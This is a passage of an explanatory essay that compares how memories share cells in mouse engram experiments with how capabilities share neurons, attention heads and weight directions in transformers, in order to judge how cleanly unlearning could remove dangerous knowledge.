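Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2013) report in *CREB and neuronal selection for memory trace* that the toxin killed fewer than 15% of the cells in the lateral amygdala. Two, five and twelve days later, the mice froze little at the tone, and there was no sign of the memory returning. Killing a similar number of random cells had no such effect. Mice that had lost the memory could learn it again, and mice that lost the cells before training learned normally.

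Diphtheria toxin kills cells by blocking protein synthesis, which could by itself disturb a memory that a mouse has just recalled. *Continuing the search for the engram* (Josselyn, 2010) describes a control for this, in which mice got the toxin in their home cage without a memory test beforehand and still lost the memory.

Killing under 15% of the region's cells was enough to erase the memory, even though Hebb's assemblies should survive the loss of a few cells. The extra CREB had made the memory form preferentially in the infected cells, so the cells that died may have made up much of the assembly. Josselyn acknowledges that the full memory trace probably extended beyond those cells.

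The toxin did not erase a fear memory that the mice had formed before the virus raised their CREB levels. This would be expected if the older memory used mostly other cells, so the result is little evidence about memories that overlap heavily.

### Memories formed close together share cells

A neuron that takes part in learning stays easier to excite for several hours. If the animal learns something else during that time, the new memory tends to recruit many of the same cells. Josselyn and Tonegawa describe experiments by Rashid and colleagues (2016), who gave mice two fear trainings. The two memories shared cells in the lateral amygdala when the second training came between 30 minutes and 6 hours after the first, but used largely separate cells when it came 24 hours later.

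Rashid and colleagues also repeatedly presented the cue for one of two overlapping memories without a shock until the mice stopped freezing, a procedure called *extinction*. The mice then froze less at the cue for the other memory too, although that memory had never undergone extinction.

Cai, Aharoni and colleagues (2016), in *A shared neural ensemble links distinct contextual memories encoded close in time*, found something similar in the hippocampus. Mice that explored two boxes within a day used more of the same cells for both than mice that explored them a week apart. When the mice later received a shock in one box, those that had explored both within a day also became afraid of the other.

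The number of cells two memories share depends on more than timing, and the brain apparently has some control over it. *The prefrontal cortex controls memory organization in the hippocampus* reports that switching off part of the prefrontal cortex while mice explored a second box increased the overlap in one part of the hippocampus, even when the mice had explored the first box seven days earlier.

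### Silencing only the shared cells

In *Overlapping memory trace indispensable for linking, but not recalling, individual memories* (2017), Yokose, Okubo-Suzuki and colleagues tested what cells shared by two memories do. They taught mice to avoid saccharin by following it with an injection that made them ill, and separately taught them to fear a tone by pairing it with a shock. In three later sessions, they played the tone whenever the mice licked saccharin. Afterwards, saccharin alone made the mice freeze, although it had never been paired with a shock.

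The researchers counted the cells in the basolateral amygdala, which includes the lateral amygdala, that either memory activated. In the linked mice, 15.2% of these cells responded to both memories, compared with 9.1% in mice that received the saccharin without the tone and 8.2% in mice that stayed in their home cages. The counts imply that the shared cells in the linked mice were about 20% of one memory's active cells and 37% of the other's. In some models of cell assemblies, memories merge at near that level of overlap.

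Yokose and colleagues then tagged only the cells that were active during recall of both memories and silenced them with light. The mice froze less in response to saccharin, but they still avoided it, and with the light on they still froze at the tone. When the mice were tested with saccharin again without the light, the freezing came back. Each group had only 7 to 13 mice.

So the mice needed the shared cells to link the two memories, but not to recall either one. This fits auto-association, in which the remaining cells of an assembly can activate one another. But the light silenced the shared cells for only a few minutes, so they may still have stored information about each memory.

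In another experiment in the same paper, disrupting one memory did weaken the other. The researchers injected anisomycin, a drug that blocks protein synthesis, into the amygdala right after the mice had recalled the saccharin memory. A memory is unstable for a few hours after recall and needs new proteins to settle again, so the drug weakened the saccharin memory. In mice whose two memories had been linked, it also weakened the fear of the tone, even though they hadn't just heard it. That fear survived in mice whose memories had never been linked.

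The likely reason is that saccharin had become a reminder of the tone memory, so both memories were unstable when the drug was given. Extinction may have spread in a similar way in the experiments by Rashid and colleagues. The drug and extinction both act on whatever the animal recalls, and recalling one linked memory tends to bring up the other.

### Two tones and one set of amygdala cells

In *Synapse-specific representation of the identity of overlapping memory engrams*, Abdou, Shehata and colleagues (2018) went further by changing particular synapses. They trained mice to fear a 7 kHz tone, playing it for 30 seconds with a shock in the last two. During this training, they tagged active cells in the auditory cortex and the thalamus with a protein that makes cells fire under light. Five hours later, they trained the same mice to fear a 2 kHz tone. By then they had stopped the tagging, with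 doxycycline in the food and an extra injection, so the tags marked only cells active for the first tone.

The two memories shared cells in the lateral amygdala but used different cells in the auditory cortex. An amygdala cell in both memories therefore received signals about the 7 kHz tone through one set of synapses and about the 2 kHz tone through another. The researchers put the optical fibre in the amygdala, where the tagged cells' axons end. This let them change the synapses for the 7 kHz tone but not the others on the same cells.

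Slow pulses of light weaken a synapse and fast bursts strengthen it. Abdou and colleagues gave 900 pulses at one per second. Afterwards the mice had lost their fear of the 7 kHz tone but kept their fear of the 2 kHz tone. Strengthening the same synapses with ten bursts at 100 pulses per second also affected recall of only the memory they belonged to.

Drugs gave the same result. Mice that recalled one tone and then received two drugs together in the amygdala lost that memory and kept the other. This is hard to reconcile with the saccharin experiment, in which anisomycin damaged linked memories. One difference is that Yokose and colleagues had their mice repeatedly recall both memories together, while the mice in the two-tone experiment learned the tones hours apart. Perhaps recalling one tone did not reactivate the other memory strongly enough to make it unstable.

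As first published, the paper had a figure in which two panels meant to show different groups of mice came from the same image. Abdou and colleagues published an erratum in August 2018. They explained that they had picked the example images after counting the cells, and that the error therefore affected neither the counts nor the conclusions.

The cell-assembly explanation of collateral damage requires different memories to share many connections. The memories of the two tones shared cells, but the mouse's brain distinguished them by their synapses, and the researchers could remove one without harming the other. The experiment doesn't show that these memories shared many synapses, and neither do the other studies of overlap in mice, which counted cells rather than synapses.

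The experiment doesn't rule out that the two memories shared synapses. Both made the mice freeze, so they probably used many of the same synapses in the pathway out of the amygdala. Weakening those might have stopped the mice from freezing at either tone.

Tones of 2 and 7 kHz are also far apart, and mice easily distinguish them. In the mathematics of shared storage, they are close to the case of perpendicular keys, where erasing one item does not affect the other. Tones of 7 and 7.5 kHz would probably excite many of the same cells in the auditory cortex and reach the amygdala through many of the same synapses. Weakening the synapses for one tone might then damage the memory of the other.

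### Evidence from other laboratories

Kaoru Inokuchi's laboratory at the University of Toyama ran both the saccharin and the two-tone experiments, so evidence from other laboratories matters. Josselyn and Tonegawa describe a motor cortex study in which researchers shrank the synapses that had strengthened as mice learned a movement. The mice got worse at that movement but not at a similar one.

In *Synaptic plasticity-dependent competition rule influences memory formation*, Jeong, Cho and colleagues (2021) used light to prepare a few inputs to the amygdala that fear training doesn't normally strengthen, so that training would strengthen them. The fear memory then formed preferentially in the cells they had manipulated. When they used light to weaken the synapses shortly after training, this preference disappeared. The study didn't compare two overlapping memories, but it supports the idea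 that particular synapses help determine where the brain stores a memory.

Miry, Li and Chen (2021) argue in *The Quest for the Hippocampal Memory Engram* that if the brain stored memories only by making whole cells more excitable, erasing one memory would seriously disturb any other that used the same cells. Since researchers have erased one memory and spared another, something finer than the cell must distinguish the two memories.

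Dendrites, the branches where a neuron receives most of its input, are a level between the cell and the synapse. Nearby synapses on one branch can strengthen together. *Compartmentalized dendritic plasticity in the mouse retrosplenial cortex links contextual memories formed close in time* connects memory linking to changes in these branches. Choucry, Nomoto and Inokuchi (2024) propose in their review, *Engram mechanisms of memory linking and identity*, that memories share neurons but remain separable because they use different dendrites and synapses. If linked memories also tend to use the same branches, individual synapses would be the cleanest place to separate them.

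### Silent engrams

A mouse that no longer freezes in a place it learned to fear may still have the memory. In *Engram cells retain memory under retrograde amnesia*, Ryan, Roy and colleagues (2015) tagged cells in the dentate gyrus while mice learned to fear a box, then immediately gave the mice anisomycin. The next day the mice froze very little in the box, so by the usual test they had forgotten the fear. But they froze when the researchers activated the tagged cells with light, even eight days after training.

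Researchers call this a *silent engram*, one that natural cues can't activate but direct stimulation can. Its cells have weaker synapses than normal engram cells and fewer dendritic spines, the small outgrowths where most excitatory synapses sit. When researchers genetically increased the number of spines, the mice could again recall the memory from natural cues. Silent engrams also occur without drugs. *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* lists an experiment in which light brought back memories from infancy that adult mice had forgotten.

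Abdou and colleagues used the same kind of test to find out whether they had really erased a memory. They trained mice on the 7 kHz tone alone, had them recall it, and then injected one of three solutions into the lateral amygdala. JST, the Japanese agency that funded the work, summarises the results:

| Injection after recall | Freezing at the tone | Freezing when light activated the memory's cells |
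|---|---|---|
| Salt solution | Normal | Yes |
| Anisomycin | Reduced | Yes |
| Anisomycin and tat-beclin | None beyond baseline | No |

Anisomycin stops cells from making new proteins, and tat-beclin makes them break down some of their existing ones. Light could still bring the memory back after anisomycin alone, but the researchers could not revive it after the combination. In a further experiment with ten mice in each group, they tagged the amygdala cells themselves. Stimulating these cells at 10 or 20 pulses per second didn't bring the memory back, and it had not returned at a later date. The strength of the synapses had also returned to its level before training.

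Even so, Abdou and colleagues concluded only that the engram no longer existed in that circuit. Shining light into the amygdala doesn't test whether the memory remains elsewhere in the brain.

The stronger evidence of erasure comes from the drug combination. When the researchers used light to weaken the synapses for one of two tones, they may only have silenced the memory. Josselyn and Tonegawa describe an earlier experiment in rats in which one series of light pulses weakened the synapses and removed a fear response, and another strengthened them and restored it. The researchers could repeat this cycle. Weakening a synapse can therefore stop a memory from affecting behaviour in a way that is easy to reverse.

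Extinction is even less like erasure. After extinction training, fear often returns with time, after stress, or when the animal meets the cue in a new place. In one experiment that Josselyn and Tonegawa describe, mice seemed to have lost a fear six days after extinction, but by day 29 the fear had returned and the cells of the original memory were active again. The mice had formed another memory, in different cells, that suppressed the fear for a while. When the researchers activated this other memory with light, the fear did not return.

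### Moving from one fear memory to a whole brain

Fear of a tone is about the simplest memory a mouse can have, and freezing is a narrow measure of it. A mouse that no longer freezes might still recognise the tone or remember the room where it first heard it. None of these experiments erased a skill or a body of related knowledge.

Most of these experiments also changed one brain region at a time, but a single memory involves many. Josselyn and Tonegawa describe a preliminary study that mapped candidate engram cells for one fear memory across 409 regions of the mouse brain and found that many of these groups of cells were connected and became active together. When a mouse fears a particular place, cells in the hippocampus may represent the place and cells in the amygdala the danger. Removing the amygdala's part of the memory could leave a mouse that still recognizes the place but isn't afraid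 of it.

The cells that hold a memory also change. In *Excitability-Independent Memory Allocation for Repeated Event* (2022), Cho, Lee and colleagues gave mice the same fear training twice, 24 hours apart. After the second training, the amygdala cells that first encoded the memory were no longer necessary for recalling it, so killing them then would presumably have had little effect on recall. Over longer periods, recall comes to depend less on the hippocampus and more on the prefrontal cortex. In one experiment, prefrontal cells that had been active during training did not respond to the box two days later but did after thirteen days.

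Guskjolen and Cembrowski (2023), in *Engram neurons*, warn that the usual criteria for engram cells may be too rigid to fit memory traces in real brains. One day after training, researchers may be able to erase a fear memory through a few hundred cells in the amygdala, but if they wait a month, the memory may depend on other cells in other regions.

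## Do transformers spread a capability over shared parts?

A trained transformer's weights stay fixed, whereas the cells that hold a mouse's memory can change within a day. Researchers can also record every activation in a transformer and switch off any part they choose, so they should be able to find out whether one capability shares its parts with others. So far, the answer depends on whether they examine directions of activity, single neurons, attention heads or components of the weights.

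### More features than dimensions

For each token, a transformer carries a list of numbers, called the *residual stream*, from layer to layer. Every attention head and MLP layer adds to it. A *feature* is anything about the text that the network represents there, such as that a sentence is in French or that a number is a year. If every feature needed its own position, a list of 4,096 numbers could hold only 4,096 features.

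A network uses *superposition* when it represents more features than it has units, as overlapping directions of activity. Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic set out the theory in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) and trained tiny networks that did this. In one example, which *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* explains for general readers, two neurons represent five features. The features can be directions in a plane, spaced 72 degrees apart. Later layers can measure how strongly a feature is present by taking the dot product of the current activity and that feature's direction. When one feature is present on its own, its reading is 1, and the reading for each other feature is the cosine of the angle between the two directions.

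| Features present | Reading for 1 | Reading for 2 | Reading for 3 | Reading for 4 | Reading for 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

If later layers ignore any reading below 0.4, they get the first two cases right. But when features 1 and 3 occur together, they nearly cancel, and the only reading above 0.4 is for feature 2, which isn't present. The scheme works only if features that interfere with each other rarely occur together. The networks that Elhage and colleagues trained used superposition when each feature was rarely active.

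The example also shows how one neuron can respond to several features. If feature 1 points along the first neuron, that neuron's activity is 1 for feature 1, 0.31 for features 2 and 5, and −0.81 for features 3 and 4. Switching the neuron off removes feature 1 completely, and lowers the readings for features 2 and 5 by about 10% and those for features 3 and 4 by about 65%. In general, removing one feature's direction lowers another feature's reading by a fraction equal to the squared cosine of the angle between their directions.

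Five directions in a plane have to overlap a lot, but two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions have a typical cosine of only about 0.016. Removing one would lower the other's reading by about 0.02%, so superposition doesn't predict much collateral damage between unrelated subjects in a large model. Related subjects may point in similar directions, though, and at a cosine of 0.6, removing one would lower the other's reading by 36%.

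These figures are reliable only if a direction has the same meaning at every strength, which is not always true. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained one vector that steered a language model towards a different task at each of four strengths. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that steered the model towards one task each when used separately, but towards an unrelated task when used together. The angle between two directions may therefore be a poor guide to how much removing one would harm the other.

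### How many jobs does one neuron have?

In a transformer, *neuron* usually means a unit between the two weight matrices of an MLP layer. For several years, most researchers thought neurons were a poor place to look for separate features. Anthropic (2023) explained that many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. The standard example was a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers instead began training a second network, often a *sparse autoencoder*, to rewrite a model's activity as a longer list of features, each intended to have one meaning.

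Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire helped find some of the early evidence for superposition, but argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that researchers, Cammarata included, had misread it. In Inception v1, a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata reports that no later neuron recovers it. Almost no neurons in the model's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data.

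For language models, Cammarata relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. In these audits, a neuron's positive and negative activations count as two "poles". Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. The percentages depend on the cutoff for ignoring weak activations and on what counts as one job. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

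On this account, much of what looked like arbitrary mixing comes from neurons gradually starting to respond to inputs related to those they already detect. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". When a network has less capacity, its neurons cover broader categories, so one neuron might respond to all cars instead of one type of car.

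A neuron can therefore represent a single concept and still be used for both a dangerous subject and a harmless one. A neuron for viruses would count as clean in Cammarata's audit, but a model might use it for questions about both vaccines and weapons. If Cammarata is right, unlearning should do little damage to unrelated subjects through shared neurons, but it could still damage knowledge closely related to the dangerous subject.

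Work from Anthropic's fellows programme shows how a dangerous capability could share parts with unrelated knowledge. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, one neuron adds the name "John" both in answers about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in answers about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Switching it off to remove knowledge of hacking tools would also remove some of the model's support for naming John as the Gospel's author.

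A neuron can contribute the same thing to two unrelated facts. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that you usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, because the model recalls facts through several paths. These neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. So a fact is spread over many neurons, and other facts probably use some of the same ones.

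Measurements of how many neurons a model needs at once give more mixed evidence. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model in which each token passes through only a few of many alternative MLP blocks. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen blocks, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They concluded that most neurons have one dominant role, although some are polysemantic.

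*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply, points out that this test left alone one block that every token passes through. With that block counted, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. The reply also measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within the same 2.9% rise in error. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. A prediction in a large model therefore depends on a very large number of neurons, even if each neuron has a clear function. These counts don't show whether a model uses the same neurons for two subjects.

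In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) still expects superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not in the MLP neurons. She argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. She also cites results from VPD, a method that splits a network's weights into subcomponents. It found fewer active subcomponents in the MLP layers than there were neurons.

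Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, still treat superposition as real in both neurons and weights. Features have to pass through a residual stream with far fewer dimensions than there are features, so a weight that connects two of them can also connect others by accident. In the example with five features, a later unit that should respond only to feature 1 also gets an input of 0.31 from feature 2. Turner and colleagues call these connections *interference weights* when they are useless or harmful to the model. Some connect features that never occur together in the data, so two subjects can look more entangled in a model's weights than they are when the model runs.

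### Switching off five attention heads

The best recent evidence that capabilities can be separated comes from attention heads. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the heads that a capability depends on by setting their output to zero. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so testing every head, switching off the most important one and repeating until five are off takes 5,120 evaluations of the model.

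They needed only about 100, because they switched off many heads at a time. In each run they measured the model's accuracy y<sub>i</sub>, and then fitted

y<sub>i</sub> = β<sub>0</sub> + Σ<sub>j</sub> Φ<sub>ij</sub> · x<sub>j</sub> + ε<sub>i</sub>

where β<sub>0</sub> is the normal accuracy, Φ<sub>ij</sub> is 1 if head j was off in run i and 0 if it was on, x<sub>j</sub> is the effect of switching off head j, and ε<sub>i</sub> is noise. With 1,024 unknown effects and only 100 runs, many solutions fit. *Compressed sensing* is a way to choose among them when nearly all the effects are zero. Bair and colleagues used a regression that penalises non-zero effects, and took the five heads with the most negative ones.

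They tested mathematics on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and code on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. The general score is the average score on four other benchmarks, including MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects. The table gives the changes in percentage points after they switched off five heads.

| Model | GSM8K, maths heads off | General score, maths heads off | MBPP, code heads off | General score, code heads off |
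|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −40.6 | −1.0 | −11.7 | −0.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −40.8 | −1.3 | −10.4 | −1.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −22.8 | −1.0 | −6.9 | −1.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | −23.3 | −0.2 | −36.0 | −2.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −60.5 | −1.0 | −34.9 | −3.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | −31.7 | −0.7 | −49.0 | −1.8 |

In Llama-3.1-8B, two heads alone accounted for about 35 of the 41 points lost on GSM8K. Switching off the five heads identified using GSM8K also lowered the model's score on a separate arithmetic test by 60 points, and switching off the heads identified using that arithmetic test lowered its GSM8K score by 37. Switching off the code heads lowered its score on HumanEval, another programming test, by about 16 points.

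Code depended much less on a few heads in the Llama models than in the Qwen models. Bair and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that larger models concentrate their capabilities more. The smallest Qwen model lost the most on code, and the largest lost the least on mathematics.

The five heads are necessary for mathematics but not sufficient. When Bair and colleagues kept only the heads for a task and switched off most of the others, the model still performed badly on that task. Each capability also depends on parts that many other capabilities need. Bair and colleagues found a few *universal heads*, mostly in the first two layers, and left them out of the results for particular tasks. Switching off one of these heads in Llama-3.1-8B cut the mathematics score by 81 points, code by 63 and the general score by 38, but hardly changed swearing and rhyming. With that head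 off, the model kept returning a function that tests whether a number is prime when asked to write various programs.

So mathematics in these models uses both shared heads and a few that the other benchmarks barely need. Disabling those few is enough to disable mathematics with little damage to other capabilities, since breaking one necessary part stops the whole computation. This is compatible with the cell-assembly explanation, because two assemblies can overlap heavily and still each have some cells of their own. But if dangerous capabilities are hard to remove because they share parts with other capabilities, they must have few parts of their own, or developers must be unable to find those parts.

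### The result for hazardous knowledge

Bair and colleagues also tried their method on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They found only weak localisation in Llama-3.1-8B. The attention heads for the three subjects overlapped, and no method they tried lowered accuracy by much.

In the 3B and 1B models, one or two heads accounted for most of the loss, and they were the same heads for all three subjects. Switching off one of them reduced accuracy on both WMDP and MMLU to about 25%, which is chance level, while the average of the other three general benchmarks held up. WMDP and MMLU have a very similar format, so Bair and colleagues suspect that the head helps answer multiple-choice questions that require knowledge, whatever the subject.

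Without MMLU, this head might have looked like the place where a small model stores its knowledge of weapons. The model may have known as much about pathogens as before but been unable to pick an answer from the list. The experiment supports sharing, but the subjects could share a way of answering questions rather than knowledge of biology or chemistry.

The contrast with arithmetic may come from the type of task. Bair and colleagues use the word "capability" for behaviour that doesn't rely only on factual knowledge, and WMDP depends heavily on facts. WMDP questions also don't all need the same operation, as addition problems do. The ability to plan an attack would draw on such facts and on general reasoning, so the results for arithmetic are a weak guide to how easily developers could remove it.

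### Separating memorised text from general skills

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the weights a model uses to recite training text word for word from those it uses more generally. They used *curvature*, which measures how sharply the model's prediction error rises as the weights move in a given direction.

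A memorised passage can depend very sharply on one direction, but each passage depends on a different one. Averaged over a lot of text, the directions for memorised passages therefore have lower curvature than the directions for general skills. For example, a direction with a curvature of 1,000 for one passage in 10,000 and zero for the rest has an average curvature of 0.1, while a direction with a curvature of 1 for every passage has an average of 1.

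To find these directions, Merullo and colleagues split each table of weights W in the MLP layers into simple components:

W = Σ<sub>ij</sub> C<sub>ij</sub> · u<sub>i</sub>v<sub>j</sub>ᵀ

Each v<sub>j</sub> is a direction in the activity that enters the table, and μ<sub>j</sub> measures how strongly ordinary text activates it. Each u<sub>i</sub> is a direction in the table's output, and λ<sub>i</sub> measures how strongly the prediction error depends on it. C<sub>ij</sub> is the amount of each component in W, and the product λ<sub>i</sub> · μ<sub>j</sub> estimates that component's curvature. They estimated these values for OLMo-2 7B, an open model with public training data, from about 20 million tokens of text. They kept the components with the highest curvature and set the others to zero.

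In one layer, the half of the components with the lowest curvature responded 23% more strongly to memorised passages than to other text, while the tenth with the highest curvature responded 26% more strongly to other text. Both groups responded to both kinds of text, so the separation is only partial.

Removing the low-curvature components stopped much of the recitation. Merullo and colleagues measured recitation by giving the model 64 tokens of a passage from its training data and checking whether it continued with the next 48 exactly. They compared their edit with BalancedSubnet, an earlier method that learns from chosen examples. On passages outside those examples, their edit suppressed far more recitation. It also left the model better at predicting ordinary text.

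The edit made the model consistently worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts. It could still find facts in a text it was given, and it kept its general logical reasoning, which sometimes improved. The tasks that got worse were the ones that had most strongly activated the deleted components. Merullo and colleagues think arithmetic and factual recall rely on specialised directions that few other tasks use, whether or not the model has memorised the particular question.

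The edit removed every component below a cut-off, and those components could include separate directions for recitation, facts and arithmetic. The result therefore doesn't show that the three share weights. Lashley's lesions had the same limitation. To test for sharing, researchers would have to remove only the components for one group of facts and measure whether arithmetic gets worse.

If factual recall uses narrow directions, removing hazardous facts may damage other capabilities less than removing the reasoning that makes those facts useful. Facts about one subject could still share directions, and the experiment didn't compare subjects.

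### What a failed task reveals about storage

Ablation identifies the parts a model needs for a task, which may not be the parts that store the relevant knowledge. Bair and colleagues' two main arithmetic heads are an example. Nikankin and colleagues (2024), whom they cite, found that one of these heads tends to pick up the first number in a sum and the other the second. Without these heads, later layers may not receive the numbers to add, even if everything they use for addition is intact.

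The opposite mistake is also possible, because a model can lose a part that stores knowledge and still pass the test. Suppose a model gives the right answer whenever its score for that answer is above 5, and two heads each add 6. Switching off one head leaves the score at 6, so the model still answers correctly, and it fails only when both heads are off. Such redundancy is common in models, and early studies that Bair and colleagues cite found that transformers can lose many of their heads and still perform well.

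Later layers can also change what they do after an ablation. If the two heads each add 6 to the score and a late layer subtracts whatever part is above 8, the final score is normally 8. After the loss of one head the score is 6 and the layer subtracts nothing, so removing a head that contributed 6 lowers the final score by only 2. Transformers also rescale the residual stream before each layer uses it, so removing one contribution makes the others relatively larger. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath et al., 2023) found that ablating one attention layer in a language model caused another to make up for some of the loss.

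Compensation happens immediately as the model runs, without retraining. It resembles the safety margin in Hebb's assemblies, but Hebb's spare pathways all lie inside one assembly, whereas the part of a transformer that compensates may normally do a different job.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that even causal analyses, such as ablation, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives. The evidence for the arithmetic heads holds up fairly well by this standard, because two different tests picked out some of the same heads and a separate study had already worked out what two of them do.

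The weak result for WMDP in Llama-3.1-8B is harder to interpret. Bair and colleagues' method assumes that the effects of switching off several heads roughly add up, and treats any interaction between heads as noise. If two heads can each supply the same hazardous knowledge, and each run switches off a tenth of all heads at random, only about one run in 100 will switch off both. The regression would probably miss them, as would a search that tests one head at a time. The knowledge may also be in the MLP layers, where many researchers think models store facts. This experiment did not switch off any part of those layers.

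## Where does the comparison between cell assemblies and transformers fail?

Hebb and Allport proposed that memories share connections, and they also described how this sharing arises, how a memory becomes active, and how it fills in a missing part. Transformers differ from cell assemblies on all three points, and some of these differences change what a developer should expect from unlearning.

### Sharing without co-occurrence

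Developers train transformers with *backpropagation*, which starts from the error in the final prediction and works backwards through the layers, calculating how a small change in each weight would affect that error. For a single connection and a single training example, it differs from Hebb's rule as follows:

Hebb: Δw<sub>ij</sub> = η · x<sub>i</sub> · x<sub>j</sub>

Backpropagation: Δw<sub>ij</sub> = η · e<sub>i</sub> · x<sub>j</sub>

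where e<sub>i</sub> measures how fast the error would fall if unit i received slightly more input. Only one factor differs. With η at 0.1 and both units at activity 1, Hebb's rule always adds 0.1 to the connection. Backpropagation adds nothing if more input to unit i wouldn't help (e<sub>i</sub> = 0), and it subtracts 0.05 if more input would make the prediction worse (e<sub>i</sub> = −0.5).

Suppose a model has learned to convert ounces to grams from recipes. When it later trains on pharmacology texts that need the same conversion, the quickest way to reduce the error may be to strengthen the connections from the new material to the units that already do the conversion. Recipes and pharmacology then share weights even if they never appear in the same document.

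Hebb's prediction that separate experience disentangles memories does not hold for networks trained by backpropagation. Even if a developer kept every dangerous document apart from every harmless one, the two subjects could come to share weights because the same operation helps with both. How much of the sharing in large models arises this way is an open question. Whatever the cause, removing one of two subjects that share weights can harm the other.

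The two rules can be hard to tell apart by the weight changes they produce. Developers usually add *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. Late in training the weights barely move, so the learning signal must on average cancel the decay and point in the same direction as the weights. Koplow, Poggio and Ziyin proved in *Ubiquity of Emergent Hebbian Dynamics in Regularized Learning* (2025) that the signal then also points partly in the direction of Hebb's rule, even if the signal is random. In a small image classifier, the cosine between the learning signal and the Hebbian update was 0.93 for an example update with strong weight decay and 0.05 for one without weight decay. Changes that look Hebbian, in a brain or a network, are therefore poor evidence about why two items share connections.

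A layer trained by backpropagation even resembles Hopfield's sum of memories. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) expresses any linear layer trained by gradient descent as a function of its training examples. In simple form,

W = W<sub>0</sub> + Σ<sub>t</sub> e<sub>t</sub>x<sub>t</sub>ᵀ

where W<sub>0</sub> is the table of weights before training, x<sub>t</sub> is the input at step t, and e<sub>t</sub> is the error signal at that step, times the learning rate. It looks as if a developer could subtract the terms that came from dangerous documents. But as with the Widrow-Hoff rule, the terms depend on one another, so without those documents the later ones would have been different too.

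### Do brains mark the synapses that hold memories?

Backpropagation can change any weight in a network, but *Memory Synapses Are Defined by Distinct Molecular Complexes* (Sossin, 2018) proposes that brains keep memories at special *memory synapses*, which contain groups of proteins that other synapses lack. Sossin argues that if a drug erases a memory but leaves ordinary signalling in the same circuit intact, the synapses it affects must differ chemically from the ones it spares.

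The best evidence comes from the sea slug *Aplysia*, which withdraws more strongly from a touch after a harmful stimulus. Part of this memory is a stronger connection between a touch-sensitive neuron and a motor neuron, and researchers can reproduce this strengthening in a dish. Drugs that block certain long-lasting enzymes removed the added strength but not the connection's original strength.

Sossin rejected the idea that brains learn as artificial networks do, by adjusting all the synapses in a local circuit, because erasing a memory seemed to affect only the synapses that learning had changed. The evidence is weaker for mammals. When Sossin wrote, nobody had checked in vertebrates whether blocking a recalled memory reverses the changes at the particular synapses that learning strengthened, and researchers disputed how specific the drugs were.

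If the proposal is right, a drug can target memory synapses by their chemistry, even if no one knows where they are. Transformer weights have no comparable label, so a weight of 0.031 could have come from a virology paper, a cookbook or random initialization. The clean erasures in mice are therefore weak evidence that erasure would be clean in a language model.

A chemical mark of this kind would distinguish memory synapses from other synapses, but it wouldn't distinguish one memory's synapses from another's. In the mouse drug experiments, recall singled out one memory by making it unstable. Unlearning has a rough equivalent, since running the forget set through a model shows which weights affect its answers, but these include weights the model also uses for other subjects.

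### One pass through the layers

Activity in a cell assembly circulates, so active cells can switch on the assembly's inactive ones. In a transformer, activity moves only from earlier layers to later ones as the model processes a token. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) illustrates the problem this causes with an example of a man who takes his fishing pole to the bank. A model may work out that this is a river bank only in a deep layer, and the shallow layers can't use that result when they process the next words. When asked whether the bank had a cash machine, Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google, 2025) sometimes answered that it very probably did. Newer models make this mistake much less often.

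*Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications* (Chytas and Singh, 2026) argues that transformers do have something like assemblies. Chytas and Singh gave Llama-3.1-8B seven prompts about each of four fictional worlds, including Narnia and Star Wars. The prompts shared almost no keywords, but by layer 24 the activations had formed one cluster per world. They interpret the clusters as *attractors*, states that a system moves towards from many starting points, and approximate the layers by one simple operation repeated many times.

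The clusters show that the model represents related prompts in similar ways, but not that it can repair a damaged memory. Hopfield's network applies the same connections repeatedly until its state stops changing, whereas each layer of a standard transformer has its own weights and acts once per token. Prompts about Narnia might cluster simply because the layers extract what the prompts have in common.

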